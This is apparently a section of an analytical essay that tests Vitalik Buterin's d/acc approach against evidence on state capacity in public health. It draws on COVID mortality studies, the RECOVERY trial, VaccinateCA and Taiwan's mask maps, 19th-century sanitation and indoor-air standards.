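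The unreliability of government support is still a serious objection to the critic's case. A vaccine program takes longer than an American presidential term, and a defense that one official can cancel has the single point of failure that d/acc's supporters want to avoid. They have good reason to want several governments and foundations to fund the same work.

Contracts that are harder to cancel could also help. Moderna's contract, like most federal contracts, let the government withdraw whenever it judged that doing so was in its interest. This protected taxpayers from paying for vaccines that nobody would use, but such clauses also make it easy for a later administration to abandon useful work. A government that wanted companies to prepare for the next pandemic could limit this right for several years, or promise enough compensation to make cancellation expensive. It would then lose some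 money on projects that should have ended early, much as it accepted in 2020 that some of the doses it ordered might be worthless.

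## Public-health systems and the course of the pandemic

Vaccines reached most people in 2021 or later. Until then, countries relied on the hospitals, laboratories and health departments they already had, and on the public's cooperation. If d/acc's critics are right about the value of capable states, the better-run countries should have lost fewer people.

Early figures suggested the reverse. In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, but by the end of 2021 it had reported more than 800,000 COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country.

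### Did better-run countries lose fewer people?

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated what each country's infection rate would have been if it had average wealth, altitude, population density and seasonal disease patterns, then tested whether the remaining differences correlated with 28 factors that policy can influence. Neither the index nor a standard rating of government effectiveness predicted infections or the share of infected people who died. But countries had fewer infections where people trusted one another and their government, and where there was less corruption.

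This counts against the critic, but the method may understate the effect of state capacity. Rich countries tend to have capable governments, so adjusting for wealth can also remove part of that effect. The infection rates are also model estimates, and some are hard to believe, such as 988 infections per 1,000 people in Afghanistan and one per 1,000 in China. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained after the adjustments.

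Deaths are easier to count than infections, but age differences confound comparisons of deaths between countries. Countries with capable governments tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. A capable state could therefore do everything well and still lose more people than a badly run country where half the population is under 20. Capable states also count their dead more completely, which makes them look worse still.

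Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for under-reported deaths and for differences in age structure. For each of 183 countries, they divided excess deaths by the number of deaths expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate for that age. Before the correction for age, countries with higher index scores tended to have slightly more excess deaths, though the correlation of 0.11 could easily be chance. After the correction, they tended to have lower ratios (a correlation of −0.39). Among countries of similar income, a score five points higher went with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average ratio of 1.79.

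Several of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index, but they reported a result unfavorable to it. Many countries don't register deaths reliably, so modelers have to estimate excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main set of estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, the link between the overall index and deaths disappeared. Only the part of the index that covers a country's general condition, including its politics, infrastructure and quality of government, still predicted fewer deaths.

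Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) measured state capacity more directly in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data*, and their results fit that exception. They used experts' ratings of how far each country's officials follow the law and treat people impartially. Across 165 countries, after adjusting for income, age and several other differences, moving from the lowest rating to the highest was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. No real government changes that much, but a tenth of that change would correspond to about 3,200 fewer deaths in a country of ten million. A quite different index of state capacity gave a similar estimate.

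The analysis used *The Economist*'s estimates, the same ones with which the advantage of a high preparedness score had disappeared. Officials who do their jobs properly seem to have mattered more than the plans and laboratories that raise a country's score on the index. I would not put much weight on the exact number, though.

For countries without reliable death records, *The Economist* estimated the missing figures with an algorithm whose inputs include ratings of political freedom, so the algorithm may have produced part of the pattern.

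Knutsen and Kolvani also found that better administration helped more in more democratic countries. In the most autocratic ones, they could not distinguish its effect from zero. This is some of the best evidence that infrastructural power without despotism is worth having. Autocracies looked good mainly because they hid deaths. They reported an average of 39 per 100,000 people, against 116 in democracies, but left out roughly another 152. China may be an exception, since it held infections down for almost three years, but the data end before it abandoned its controls in December 2022, after which the virus spread through the country within weeks.

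da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2023), in *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries*, reached a similar result for 2020 through 2022. Countries that scored well on corruption, government effectiveness, regulation and the rule of law had fewer excess deaths and started vaccinating earlier. Despite the title, the main models cover only 131 to 143 countries. They also rely on *The Economist*'s estimates, so they are not fully independent support.

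In a newer study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided guesswork by leaving out countries with incomplete records. They followed 59 countries through 2024. Across all the countries, higher preparedness scores were associated with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly vanished when they compared advanced economies only with one another, and emerging economies likewise. Much of the overall link therefore came from the gap between richer and poorer countries. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect, so the result doesn't prove that preparation is useless.

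These studies moderately support the critic. Countries with honest, competent administrations probably had fewer deaths, but nobody can say how much of the difference the administration caused. The studies also don't show that power has to be centralized. *Institutions and the uneven geography of the first wave*, a study of European regions, found that regions with more autonomy, which have their own governments as the Swiss cantons do, did better than those under more centralized rule.

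### Trust as a part of capacity or a rival to it

Bollyky's study associated higher trust with fewer infections. If those associations were causal, raising trust in government at least to Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust between people would have prevented about 40%. About a quarter of countries score higher than Denmark, so it is not an extreme case.

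Buterin could reasonably cite this result in support of d/acc. People who trust their neighbors may wear masks and stay home when sick without being ordered to, which is how his imagined pandemic of 2042 ends. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* reports fewer deaths where Americans trusted one another more, so trust also seems to matter under a single national government.

But trust may partly be a product of good government. Bollyky and colleagues found that trust between people was lowest where corruption and income inequality were high, and governments influence both. Someone who has to bribe a clerk for a permit has good reason to distrust officials and strangers. If capable government builds trust, and trust reduces infections, a comparison of countries with equal trust would leave out much of government's effect. If trust instead comes from older social habits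 that also make a country easy to govern, the state may be getting credit for the effects of those habits.

Ed Dolan, an economist writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank that campaigns for state capacity, reanalyzed data for 152 countries in *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid* (2022). Among the weakest states, recorded infections rose with capacity, probably because the stronger of these states had older populations and counted cases better. Among states of above-average capacity, infections fell as capacity rose. The United States ranked 14th for capacity, and all 13 countries above it had lower infection rates.

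Dolan then tried to predict reported deaths from the quality of health systems and from factors such as age and accurate counting. These explained about 40% of the variation, and adding trust raised that to 51%. These figures overstate the fit a little, because he measured accurate counting partly by the number of reported deaths, the outcome he was predicting. His conclusion that trust affects deaths both directly and by making governments more capable is plausible, but comparing countries at one point in time can't establish it. Researchers would need to see whether trust rises after a government improves.

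### What the National Health Service made possible

Britain's RECOVERY trial comes closer than most comparisons between countries to showing what a public system did that nobody else could have done. In early 2020, doctors everywhere were giving COVID-19 patients drugs that might help, but few could tell whether they worked. Oxford professors Martin Landray and Peter Horby proposed testing several existing drugs at once in hospitals across Britain.

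They finished a draft plan on March 10 and enrolled the first patient nine days later, according to the University of Oxford's *RECOVERY Trial*, an account the university wrote for a national assessment of research. Three things made this possible:

- **Hospitals.** The National Health Service (NHS) runs most British hospitals. On March 16, England's chief medical officer and the NHS medical director urged all of them to join, and 176 hospital organizations did.
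- **Little paperwork.** Staff obtained consent, answered a few questions about the patient, and received a randomly chosen treatment. Most patients needed only one more form.
- **Records.** The researchers learned what happened to patients afterward by linking the trial to data the NHS already collected.

By June 8 the trial had enrolled 11,303 people. In one comparison, 2,104 patients received dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that had been in use for decades, and 4,321 received only the usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group and 25.7% of the usual-care group had died. The drug cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator. It did not help patients who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator.

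A small trial can miss a difference of 2.8 percentage points. In a trial as large as RECOVERY, luck in who gets which treatment typically shifts the result by about 1.1 points, so an effect of 2.8 stands out. With 150 patients in each group, luck would typically shift it by about five points, which could easily hide the benefit or reverse it. *Host-Based Treatments for Severe COVID-19* also lists CoDEX, a Brazilian trial of the same drug that was about this size, with 299 patients. It found that patients given the drug spent more days alive and off a ventilator, but it was too small to settle whether fewer of them died.

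Researchers can pool small trials. The WHO later did this for steroids, and RECOVERY supplied the largest share of patients. But pooling works only if the trials test similar treatments and measure the same outcomes, and most did not. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reported in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials worldwide belonged to randomized trials large enough to give a useful answer.

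The British government recommended dexamethasone within four hours of the announcement on June 16. Its use among COVID-19 patients in American hospitals rose from 28% to 52% in two weeks. The University of Oxford cites an estimate that the drug saved 650,000 lives worldwide by the end of 2020, with a range of 240,000 to 1.4 million. The estimate depends on the drug having worked as well in places short of oxygen as elsewhere, so the lower end of the range may be safer to use.

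RECOVERY also showed that hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug, did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The American government had authorized the drug for emergency use in March and distributed millions of doses before withdrawing the authorization in June. A state can distribute a useless treatment as efficiently as a good one. Independent researchers are valuable because they can test what officials recommend.

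The trial began with £2.1 million of public money, according to *The RECOVERY trial*, an account by UKRI, Britain's research funding agency. Private donors could easily have afforded that. The expensive part was the existing health service, with its staff, beds and records. But *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* estimates that the trial enrolled only 15% of COVID-19 patients in British hospitals, with rates ranging from 3% to 80% between sites. If more NHS hospitals had matched the best ones, doctors would have had the answer sooner.

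Large trials don't require a national health service. Private donors largely paid for the TOGETHER trial in Brazil, which tested the antidepressant fluvoxamine on about 1,500 outpatients in 2021. But the trial worked with local public clinics and took most of a year to enroll those patients. Decentralized science can run a good trial, but it would struggle to match the NHS's speed in an emergency without a comparable network of hospitals and records.

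### Phone calls in California and mask maps in Taiwan

Poor information, as well as poor delivery, slowed the start of vaccination in the United States. In January 2021 California was among the slowest states at using the doses it had received. Officials knew where they had shipped vaccine, but residents could not easily find out which pharmacy still had some or whom it would accept, so elderly people spent days calling around.

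Patrick McKenzie, a software writer living in Tokyo, suggested on Twitter that somebody call vaccine providers on everyone's behalf. Within days volunteers had set up VaccinateCA. They phoned hospitals and pharmacies, asked whether they had vaccine, who was eligible and how to book, and published the answers on a website. Hundreds of people eventually joined, and the project later covered the whole United States. In *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022), McKenzie describes a method simple enough for any health department to have used.

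The CDC had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $44 million for an appointment system that many states rejected or abandoned. The agency's public vaccine finder began listing stock in late February, more than a month after the volunteers started. McKenzie believes the project saved thousands of lives, though he has no comparison group to show how many callers would have found a dose anyway.

The volunteers' search for vaccine doses was a success for the kind of action Buterin favors. The information was scattered among thousands of pharmacists, and the volunteers could collect it without any legal authority. But they were fixing one weakness in a system that governments had otherwise paid for, and federal money had bought every dose they located. A more capable state would arguably have made the calls itself. California had the money and telephones to do so, but it had not given anyone the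 job of finding out where the doses were.

Taiwan had a similar problem with masks a year earlier, and there the government and volunteers worked together. When panic buying began in early February 2020, Howard Wu, a programmer in Tainan, built an online map where shoppers could report which convenience stores had masks. It became so popular that he soon owed Google about $20,000 for using its maps, a bill the company later waived.

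The government had already banned mask exports and taken control of what factories produced. On February 6 it began rationing masks through more than 6,000 pharmacies, where each adult could buy two a week with a national health insurance card. Audrey Tang, the digital minister, arranged for the insurance agency to publish each pharmacy's stock, updated every 30 seconds at first. Programmers, many of them from a civic technology community called g0v, used the data to build more than a hundred maps, chatbots and voice assistants.

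The maps sometimes showed masks as available after customers had claimed them, because some pharmacists handed out numbered tickets in the morning and recorded the sales later. The data was public, so users quickly noticed the errors and officials adjusted the system.

Wu's first map relied on shoppers alone for its information. It could show people where masks were, but it could not stop the first few customers from buying them all. The later maps worked because a single public insurer covered nearly everyone and recorded each sale. The insurer could therefore also see who had bought masks and where, and this kind of central record worries Buterin. The published data listed only pharmacies, so people could find masks without seeing anyone's purchases, but the government still held the records.

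Masks were only a small part of Taiwan's response, which also included border controls and strict quarantine. The country recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Its later record was less impressive, and Bollyky and colleagues list it among places that prevented infections well but where an unusually high share of infected people died.

### Who notices an outbreak

Sewage can reveal a virus before doctors see many patients, because infected people shed it whether or not they feel ill. In September 2020 the CDC set up a national monitoring network, which pays health departments to collect samples and hires a private laboratory to test many of them. A separate program, WastewaterSCAN, led by Stanford and Emory universities, used philanthropic money to test for more diseases and publish the results quickly. Companies and donor-funded programs have done a good deal of the testing, but they depend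 on American sewage plants, most of which are run by local public utilities.

Detection also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in samples from a privately run sewage works in east London. Health officials traced the virus to several boroughs and offered an extra vaccine dose to all of London's nearly one million children aged one to nine. No one is known to have been paralyzed. A volunteer laboratory might have found the virus, but it could not have identified all those children and invited them to clinics.

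Other systems look for outbreaks in what people write. EPIWATCH, which Raina MacIntyre and her colleagues developed at the University of New South Wales, uses AI to search public news reports and social media posts in many languages for signs of unusual illness. Balvi, the fund that grew out of Buterin's memecoin windfall, gave the project about $4 million in 2022. Researchers who later reviewed its data for Indonesia found that reports of severe respiratory illness rose from late January 2020, about five weeks before the government confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

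Tools that scan news and social media for outbreaks are most useful where governments are slow or dishonest, which supports d/acc. Tanzania stopped reporting cases in 2020, but some reports still appeared in its newspapers and on social media. However, finding an outbreak in old reports is easier than detecting one as it happens, because the researchers already know which signal was real. News stories about pneumonia appear every winter, and someone still has to take a sample to find out what is causing the illness.

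Taiwan's first response to the Wuhan outbreak combined publicly available information with the state's capacity to act on it. On December 30, 2019, ProMED, a disease-alert service run by a scientific society, published a report based on local health notices that had leaked onto Chinese social media. The next morning, a Taiwanese health official read about the outbreak on an internet forum, and inspectors boarded flights arriving from Wuhan that day.

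ProMED has since had trouble paying its bills. In 2023 many of its moderators suspended work in a dispute over unpaid stipends and the service's future. Doctors and governments worldwide had used its free alerts for nearly 30 years, and very few paid for them.

### What happened when Washington cut back

Federal cuts in the United States since 2025 have been an unplanned test of how easily others can replace a national public-health agency. In March 2025 the health department tried to cancel $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants to states and other recipients, though courts restored some of the money. On April 1 it announced about 2,400 job cuts at the CDC, nearly a fifth of the staff. It later reversed some of these cuts and attempted more, so counts of the total job losses differ.

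Some effects were immediate. Dallas County canceled more than 50 vaccination clinics while measles was spreading elsewhere in Texas. Milwaukee had found dangerous lead in its schools and asked the CDC for experts, but the agency refused because it had just dismissed its childhood lead team. In July the CDC stopped requiring the ten states in its food-poisoning network to track six of the eight germs.

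The flow of information has also suffered. Jeremy Jacobs and colleagues reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in January 2026 that 38 of 82 CDC databases previously updated at least monthly had stopped being updated without explanation by October 2025. Most of the 38 concerned vaccination. The missing updates make health problems harder to detect, and they were documented before much of the resulting harm could be measured.

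Measles is a poor example of that harm. The country had more than 2,200 confirmed cases in 2025, the most since the early 1990s, but the large Texas outbreak began in January, before the layoffs, in a community where many parents had already declined the vaccine. The cuts may have made outbreaks harder to control, even if they did not cause them.

States and universities replaced the CDC's advice faster than its other work. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and a group of northeastern states did much the same. The University of Minnesota's infectious disease center had already started the Vaccine Integrity Project, with money from a private foundation, to review vaccine evidence. The center also joined a medical journal in publishing outbreak reports like the CDC's. When the CDC cut its recommendations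 for all children from 17 vaccines to 11 in January 2026, many states followed the American Academy of Pediatrics instead.

Buterin's warning about relying on one authority looks sound here. Parents and doctors were better off because other bodies could review the same studies and reach their own conclusions. Advice is also cheap to produce, since a few dozen experts can serve the whole country. Laboratories, outbreak investigators and clinics cost far more, and other governments provided most of the replacements for them. States that were already well staffed could fill gaps that poorer ones could not, and a virus that spreads unnoticed in one state soon reaches the rest.

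President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026. The next day California became the first state to join the WHO's network for sharing outbreak alerts and sending experts abroad, and Illinois soon followed. But the United States had given the WHO about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, and states joining the network does not replace that money. The WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and planned to cut nearly a quarter of its staff. The United States had also provided all the central funding for the WHO's more than 700 measles laboratories around the world, which came to only about $8 million a year.

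## Clean water and clean air as public works

Clean tap water protects everyone who drinks it, whereas outbreak alerts and vaccines work only when people respond to them. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin describes the engineers who beat cholera in the 19th century as an inspiration for Balvi's clean air grants. He wants buildings to protect people from airborne germs by default, as waterworks now protect them from germs in water. Governments ordered and paid for much of that 19th-century engineering, which seems to favor his critics, though private companies did more of it than one might expect.

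### London's sewers

Three cholera epidemics killed more than 31,000 people in London between 1831 and 1854. Most officials blamed bad smells. The city's sewer commissioners tried to get rid of the smells by regularly flushing the sewers into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water. Buterin could add this to his examples of harm done by a central authority with a mistaken theory.

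The physician John Snow suspected that water spread cholera, and in 1854 he found a way to test this. Two private companies supplied many of the same streets in south London. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage in 1852, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew from the dirty stretch of the river. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among Lambeth's customers and 315 among Southwark and Vauxhall's. A law of 1852 gave the companies until 1855 to stop using the tidal Thames. Lambeth moved before it had to, but Southwark and Vauxhall took most of the time allowed.

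Sewers were harder to leave to companies, because a household that connected to one mainly protected people downstream. The *Metropolis Management Act 1855* gave London a new system of local government, including the Metropolitan Board of Works, which took over the main sewers. By 1856 the board's engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, had designed a network to carry sewage well east of the city, but ministers and engineers argued for two years over where it should end. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank so badly that members of Parliament could not use some of their rooms. Within weeks they passed a law that let the board go ahead and borrow £3 million.

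The Spectator reported in January 1859 that the Bank of England would lend the money. Londoners would repay it through a property tax of threepence in the pound for 40 years. The board then hired private contractors to do the building. The board was not especially expert. In a July 1858 debate recorded in Hansard, one member of Parliament complained that almost nobody on it had any particular qualification for the job. But it had a good engineer and could tax the whole city, which no company or parish could do.

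Cholera returned once more in 1866 and killed more than 5,000 people. Most of them lived in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet finished and a private company had supplied unfiltered water.

### American waterworks and cheap credit

Most American cities started with private water companies. *Water, Water Everywhere* (Cutler and Miller 2006) describes how poorly this worked in Boston and New York. Boston's first water company served only about 800 families. After a fire destroyed 53 houses and shops in 1825, the city spent two decades arguing about a larger supply. Private companies campaigned against a public system, and voters rejected one in 1845, but the city opened its own in 1848.

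In New York, the politician Aaron Burr obtained a charter for a water company with a clause that let it use spare capital for other business. He wanted to run a bank, and the company neglected its pipes. Three decades later it reached only a third of the built-up city. New York then built the Croton River aqueduct, which opened in 1842.

The number of American waterworks rose from 1,879 in 1890 to 9,850 in 1924, and the publicly owned share rose from 43% to 70%. Cutler and Miller doubt that the discovery of germs persuaded cities to treat water as a public good, because people had linked dirty water with disease long before. They also doubt that cities took over waterworks simply because water is a natural monopoly, since gas was one too but stayed almost entirely private.

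Cutler and Miller attribute the growth of public waterworks to cities' access to credit. In 1915 the waterworks of the largest American cities were worth more than those cities' annual revenue. Few companies could raise that much, but by the 1890s investors regarded city bonds as very safe and lent to cities at low interest rates. By 1905 waterworks were the largest item of city debt. Interest rates stayed low, whereas they should have risen if cities had merely become more eager to borrow. Cutler and Miller call their approach informal, and the evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

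If they are right, cities' advantage over companies was the ability to borrow against future taxes, not necessarily better management. Early in the 20th century, private water companies were more likely than public ones to have expensive filtration plants. One reason may be that customers could in principle sue a company whose water made them sick. The critic can credit the state with bringing water to whole cities, but has a weaker case for crediting it with filtration.

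### How many deaths clean water prevented

In *The role of public health improvements in health advances* (2005), Cutler and Miller compared 13 American cities that began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years. If deaths fell in each city soon after treatment began, but not in cities that had yet to start, the treatment probably caused the fall. Cutler and Miller credited clean water with 43% of the decline in total death rates between 1900 and 1936, and with 74% of the decline among infants.

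An *Erratum* later corrected the arithmetic. In the model, filtration and chlorination together lowered the total death rate by 1 − e^−0.13, or about 12.2%. The death rate fell by 30% over the period, so clean water accounted for 12.2/30, or about 41%, of the decline. The corrected share for infants was 59%.

*Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) found much smaller effects. In 25 cities from 1900 to 1940, filtration cut infant deaths by an estimated 11 to 12%. Chlorination, sewage treatment and stricter rules for milk had no clear effect. A 2019 version of the paper also reported a sharp fall in typhoid after filtration, but total deaths fell by only 1 to 2%, which could easily be chance.

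Part of the disagreement came from copying errors. Anderson and colleagues found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the original study were wrong, and that correcting them reduced filtration's estimated effect on infants by two-thirds. Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought, but still attributed 38% of the fall in total deaths to filtration. They traced much of the remaining gap to differences in how the studies counted years when a city had filters for only some months and in which population figures they used.

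The 38% estimate is not reliable, because such choices can shrink it to almost nothing. The benefit to infants is better supported, because both teams found one. Nearly 19% of infants in Cutler and Miller's cities died in 1900, so even an 11% reduction in those deaths would have saved about two of every 100 babies.

Neither study measures the full value of the public works, because every major American city except Baltimore already had sewers by the early 1900s. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin on Massachusetts between 1880 and 1920, when many towns were still getting clean water and sewers. Clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the fall in deaths among children under five, and nearly half of the fall among infants.

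### Three ways to clean a room's air

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration passes indoor air through a material that traps particles. HEPA filters, the best common type, catch at least 99.97% of particles, even at the sizes that are hardest to trap. Ultraviolet light damages the germs in airborne particles but doesn't remove the particles. Older ultraviolet lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin or the surface of the eye, so they can shine on an occupied room. They produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them still need ventilation.

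Engineers compare all three in air changes per hour, the number of times each hour that a device supplies a roomful of clean air or its equivalent. If a sick person breathes out virus at a steady rate and the air mixes well, the amount of virus in the air is inversely proportional to this number. Going from two air changes to six cuts the virus to a third of its original level, and adding another four cuts it only to a fifth.

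Buterin told 80,000 Hours that filtering could cut the time an average particle spends in a room from about an hour to about a minute. This means going from one air change per hour to 60, which would take a lot of noisy fans. Far-UVC light might achieve the equivalent. In a room-sized chamber in Leeds, Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five lamps reduced live airborne bacteria as fast as 184 air changes per hour would.

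Trials in occupied buildings have given less impressive results. The most encouraging, and one of the oldest, was by William Wells and his colleagues, who compared classrooms with and without ultraviolet lamps during a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941. About 13% of susceptible children in the rooms with lamps caught measles, compared with 54% in the others. Later school trials in New York State and England found little benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and at home.

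Two recent Australian trials tested air cleaning in homes for older people. In one, published in 2024, researchers put HEPA filters in the bedrooms of 135 residents for part of the study. The odds of a respiratory infection were 43% lower with the filters, but the trial was small enough that this could have been chance. In the other, published in 2025, ultraviolet devices in the shared areas of four homes were associated with about 9% fewer infections per six-week period, which could also have been chance. A secondary analysis of the whole trial found a clearer reduction of about 12%.

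Evidence from schools in the Marche region of Italy is weaker but suggests a much larger effect. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues (2022) reported that the risk of catching COVID-19 was at least 74% lower in classrooms with mechanical ventilation. Only 316 of more than 10,000 classrooms had it, and it was not randomly assigned, so the schools that had it may have differed in other ways.

The randomized trials probably understate what clean air could do if it were nearly everywhere, because participants kept breathing untreated air in other rooms. A trial that cleaned only one of a family's two wells would have the same problem. This is a reason to run larger trials, perhaps covering whole towns, but not to assume they would succeed.

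### Who pays for a visitor's air

Suppose air-cleaning equipment costs a restaurant $2,000 a year. It saves the owner $500 in staff sick days and spares customers, and the people they would have infected, $5,000 worth of illness. The restaurant should install it because the total benefit exceeds the cost, but the owner would lose $1,500. He could raise prices if customers valued the cleaner air, but they can't see it, and someone who falls ill three days later rarely knows where they were infected. That also makes it hard to sue, so restaurants would face less of the legal pressure that may have encouraged water companies to filter.

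Offices are a more promising case for private action, since the same people come every day and the employer often pays when they are sick. In a 2000 study of 3,720 employees of a Massachusetts manufacturer, Donald Milton and colleagues attributed about a third of short-term sick leave to lower ventilation, and estimated that better ventilation could save employers a net $400 per worker per year. The workers were not randomly assigned to buildings, so the true saving may be smaller. Landlords have little reason to pay for equipment that reduces their tenants' sick leave.

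In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a 2042 pandemic in which thousands of people share readings from air testers and carbon dioxide meters, with cryptography to protect their privacy. An AI assistant uses the readings to steer a man with an immune condition toward the safest restaurants. Owners would then gain customers by cleaning their air, which could work well for restaurants and shops. It would do less for pupils, prisoners and hospital patients, who can't choose their building. Carbon dioxide is also an imperfect guide to infection risk, because filters and ultraviolet lamps remove germs without lowering it.

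Air filters that are cheap for one classroom can be expensive for a whole country. A classroom with 25 people might need about 600 cubic feet per minute of clean air beyond what its ventilation supplies, which three portable HEPA filters could provide for around $750. The United States has roughly three million public-school teachers. If each has one such classroom, buying the filters would cost more than $2 billion, nearly half of the $5 billion that Buterin mentioned for a whole range of defenses. Replacement filters and electricity would add to this every year.

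Governments own most schools and many hospitals, so they could provide clean air there directly. Congress gave American schools about $190 billion in pandemic aid and allowed them to spend it on ventilation, among other uses. For privately owned buildings, a government would have to offer subsidies or make rules.

### Standard 241 and the law

Engineers have already written a suitable rule. ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and ventilation engineers, published Standard 241 in 2023 after the White House encouraged it to set a target for controlling infectious aerosols. The standard sets a minimum flow of clean air for each person in a room, and a building owner can meet it with any mixture of outdoor air, filtration and ultraviolet light that passes the required tests.

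| Space | Clean air per person, in cubic feet per minute |
|---|---|
| Office | 30 |
| Classroom | 40 |
| Restaurant | 60 |
| Gym | 80 |
| Health-care waiting room | 90 |

The required total is the figure in the table multiplied by the number of people, so a classroom with 25 people needs 25 × 40 = 1,000 cubic feet per minute. If the room measures 900 square feet and has a nine-foot ceiling, that is about 7.4 air changes per hour, and an average particle would stay for about eight minutes. This is much better than an hour but still much longer than Buterin's minute. The usual American ventilation standard is only about 15 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute for each pupil, because it is designed mainly for comfort and ordinary pollutants.

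Buildings have to meet Standard 241 only in "infection risk management mode", which owners or public authorities switch on when the risk is high. This saves energy, but the equipment has to be installed beforehand, and if a pandemic spread silently for weeks, they might switch the mode on too late. The standard also covers only infection through the shared air of a room, so it does little for someone talking face to face with a sick person.

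ASHRAE can't compel anyone to follow Standard 241, which becomes law only when a government puts it into a building code. The 2024 edition of the International Mechanical Code, a model that many American states and cities adopt, requires ordinary ventilation but not Standard 241, and states were still adopting that edition in 2025 and 2026. No federal law sets a general standard for the air in American buildings.

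Other governments have gone a little further. Belgium passed a law in 2022 that set air-quality targets for enclosed public places and planned to phase in visible carbon dioxide meters. In 2024 Lidia Morawska and colleagues proposed in *Science* that all countries set legal limits for public buildings. Campaigners launched an international pledge for healthy indoor air alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2025, but it does not require landlords to buy filters. Rules for indoor air are now at roughly the stage London's sewers had reached in 1856, when engineers had a plan but nobody had agreed to fund it.

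### How far clean air would slow an epidemic

Buterin gave 80,000 Hours the deliberately frightening example of a plague that kills 45% of the people it infects and has a reproduction number of 18, about as contagious as measles. He thought clean indoor air could plausibly bring the reproduction number down to "nine or even less" without anyone having to do anything.

Halving R would take wide coverage. Suppose that 70% of infections spread through the shared air of rooms, and that good equipment prevents 70% of those. If every room had the equipment, R would fall by 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, almost exactly Buterin's figure. If the equipped rooms accounted for only half of the infections spread through shared air, R would fall by about a quarter, to 13.6.

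An R of nine is still far too high. Buterin did not apply the 60% cooperation from his 2042 story to the plague, but even if that share of people avoided all infection, R would be 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and the outbreak would keep growing. Real precautions are weaker. If they only halved those people's chances of catching the virus and of passing it on, R would be 9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 5.

The 2042 disease disappears with 60% cooperation if filters have already brought its reproduction number, R, below 2.5. If the filters cut R by half, the disease could have started with an R of nearly 5. Buterin doesn't give its R, and a disease can be worse than Covid by being deadlier rather than more contagious.

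| R without defenses | R after clean air halves it | R if 60% also avoid all infection | Share who must avoid infection to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (roughly the first Covid virus) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 18 (Buterin's plague) | 9 | 3.6 | 89% |

These figures assume even mixing, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In practice, careful people tend to have careful friends. Suppose clean air has brought R down to 2.4 and 60% of people avoid infection. With even mixing, R falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. But if the other 40% have half of their contacts only with one another and the rest evenly across the population, 70% of their contacts are with unprotected people. Among them R is 2.4 × 0.7, or about 1.7, so the disease would keep spreading in that group.

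Clean air would still slow the plague. If each round of infections takes five days, one case grows to a million new cases per round in about 24 days at an R of 18. Filters alone would lower R to 9 and delay that point by a week, to about 31 days. Filters and 60% of people cooperating would lower R to 3.6 and delay it by a month, to 54 days. A month is how long Buterin hopes it will take to get a new vaccine to people. His plan for the plague does include vaccines and nasal sprays, but they would have to cut the remaining transmission by 72% to bring R from 3.6 to 1.

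### Rules for buildings and rules for people

Buterin replies to the critic that such infrastructure makes mandates on people unnecessary. The table supports him for a disease like the first Covid virus. Without clean air, 67% of people would have to avoid infection to stop its growth. With clean air, only 33% would, and that many might well do so voluntarily. For the plague, clean air lowers the share only from 94% to 89%. Buterin points out that people would be more willing to stay home to avoid a disease that killed nearly half its victims, but a government could hardly count on nine in ten doing so.

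Getting filters into nearly every building would probably take some compulsion too, but a milder kind. Owners would be required to install and maintain equipment, whereas rules for persons require people to take a vaccine, wear a mask or stay at home. An inspector can check a filter without learning who was in the room, and nobody would lose a job or a place at school for refusing one. An 1844 law similarly required new buildings in London to connect to a sewer. Owners would pass on some of the cost in rent and prices, but a filter rule seems much less likely to cause the anger that vaccine mandates did.

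A libertarian might still object to a standard that allows any method of cleaning the air. Buterin has less reason to, since his complaint was about compelling people, and such a standard leaves plenty of room for inventors and small firms. It would also give them customers, much as the 1852 law gave slow water companies a reason to move their intakes.

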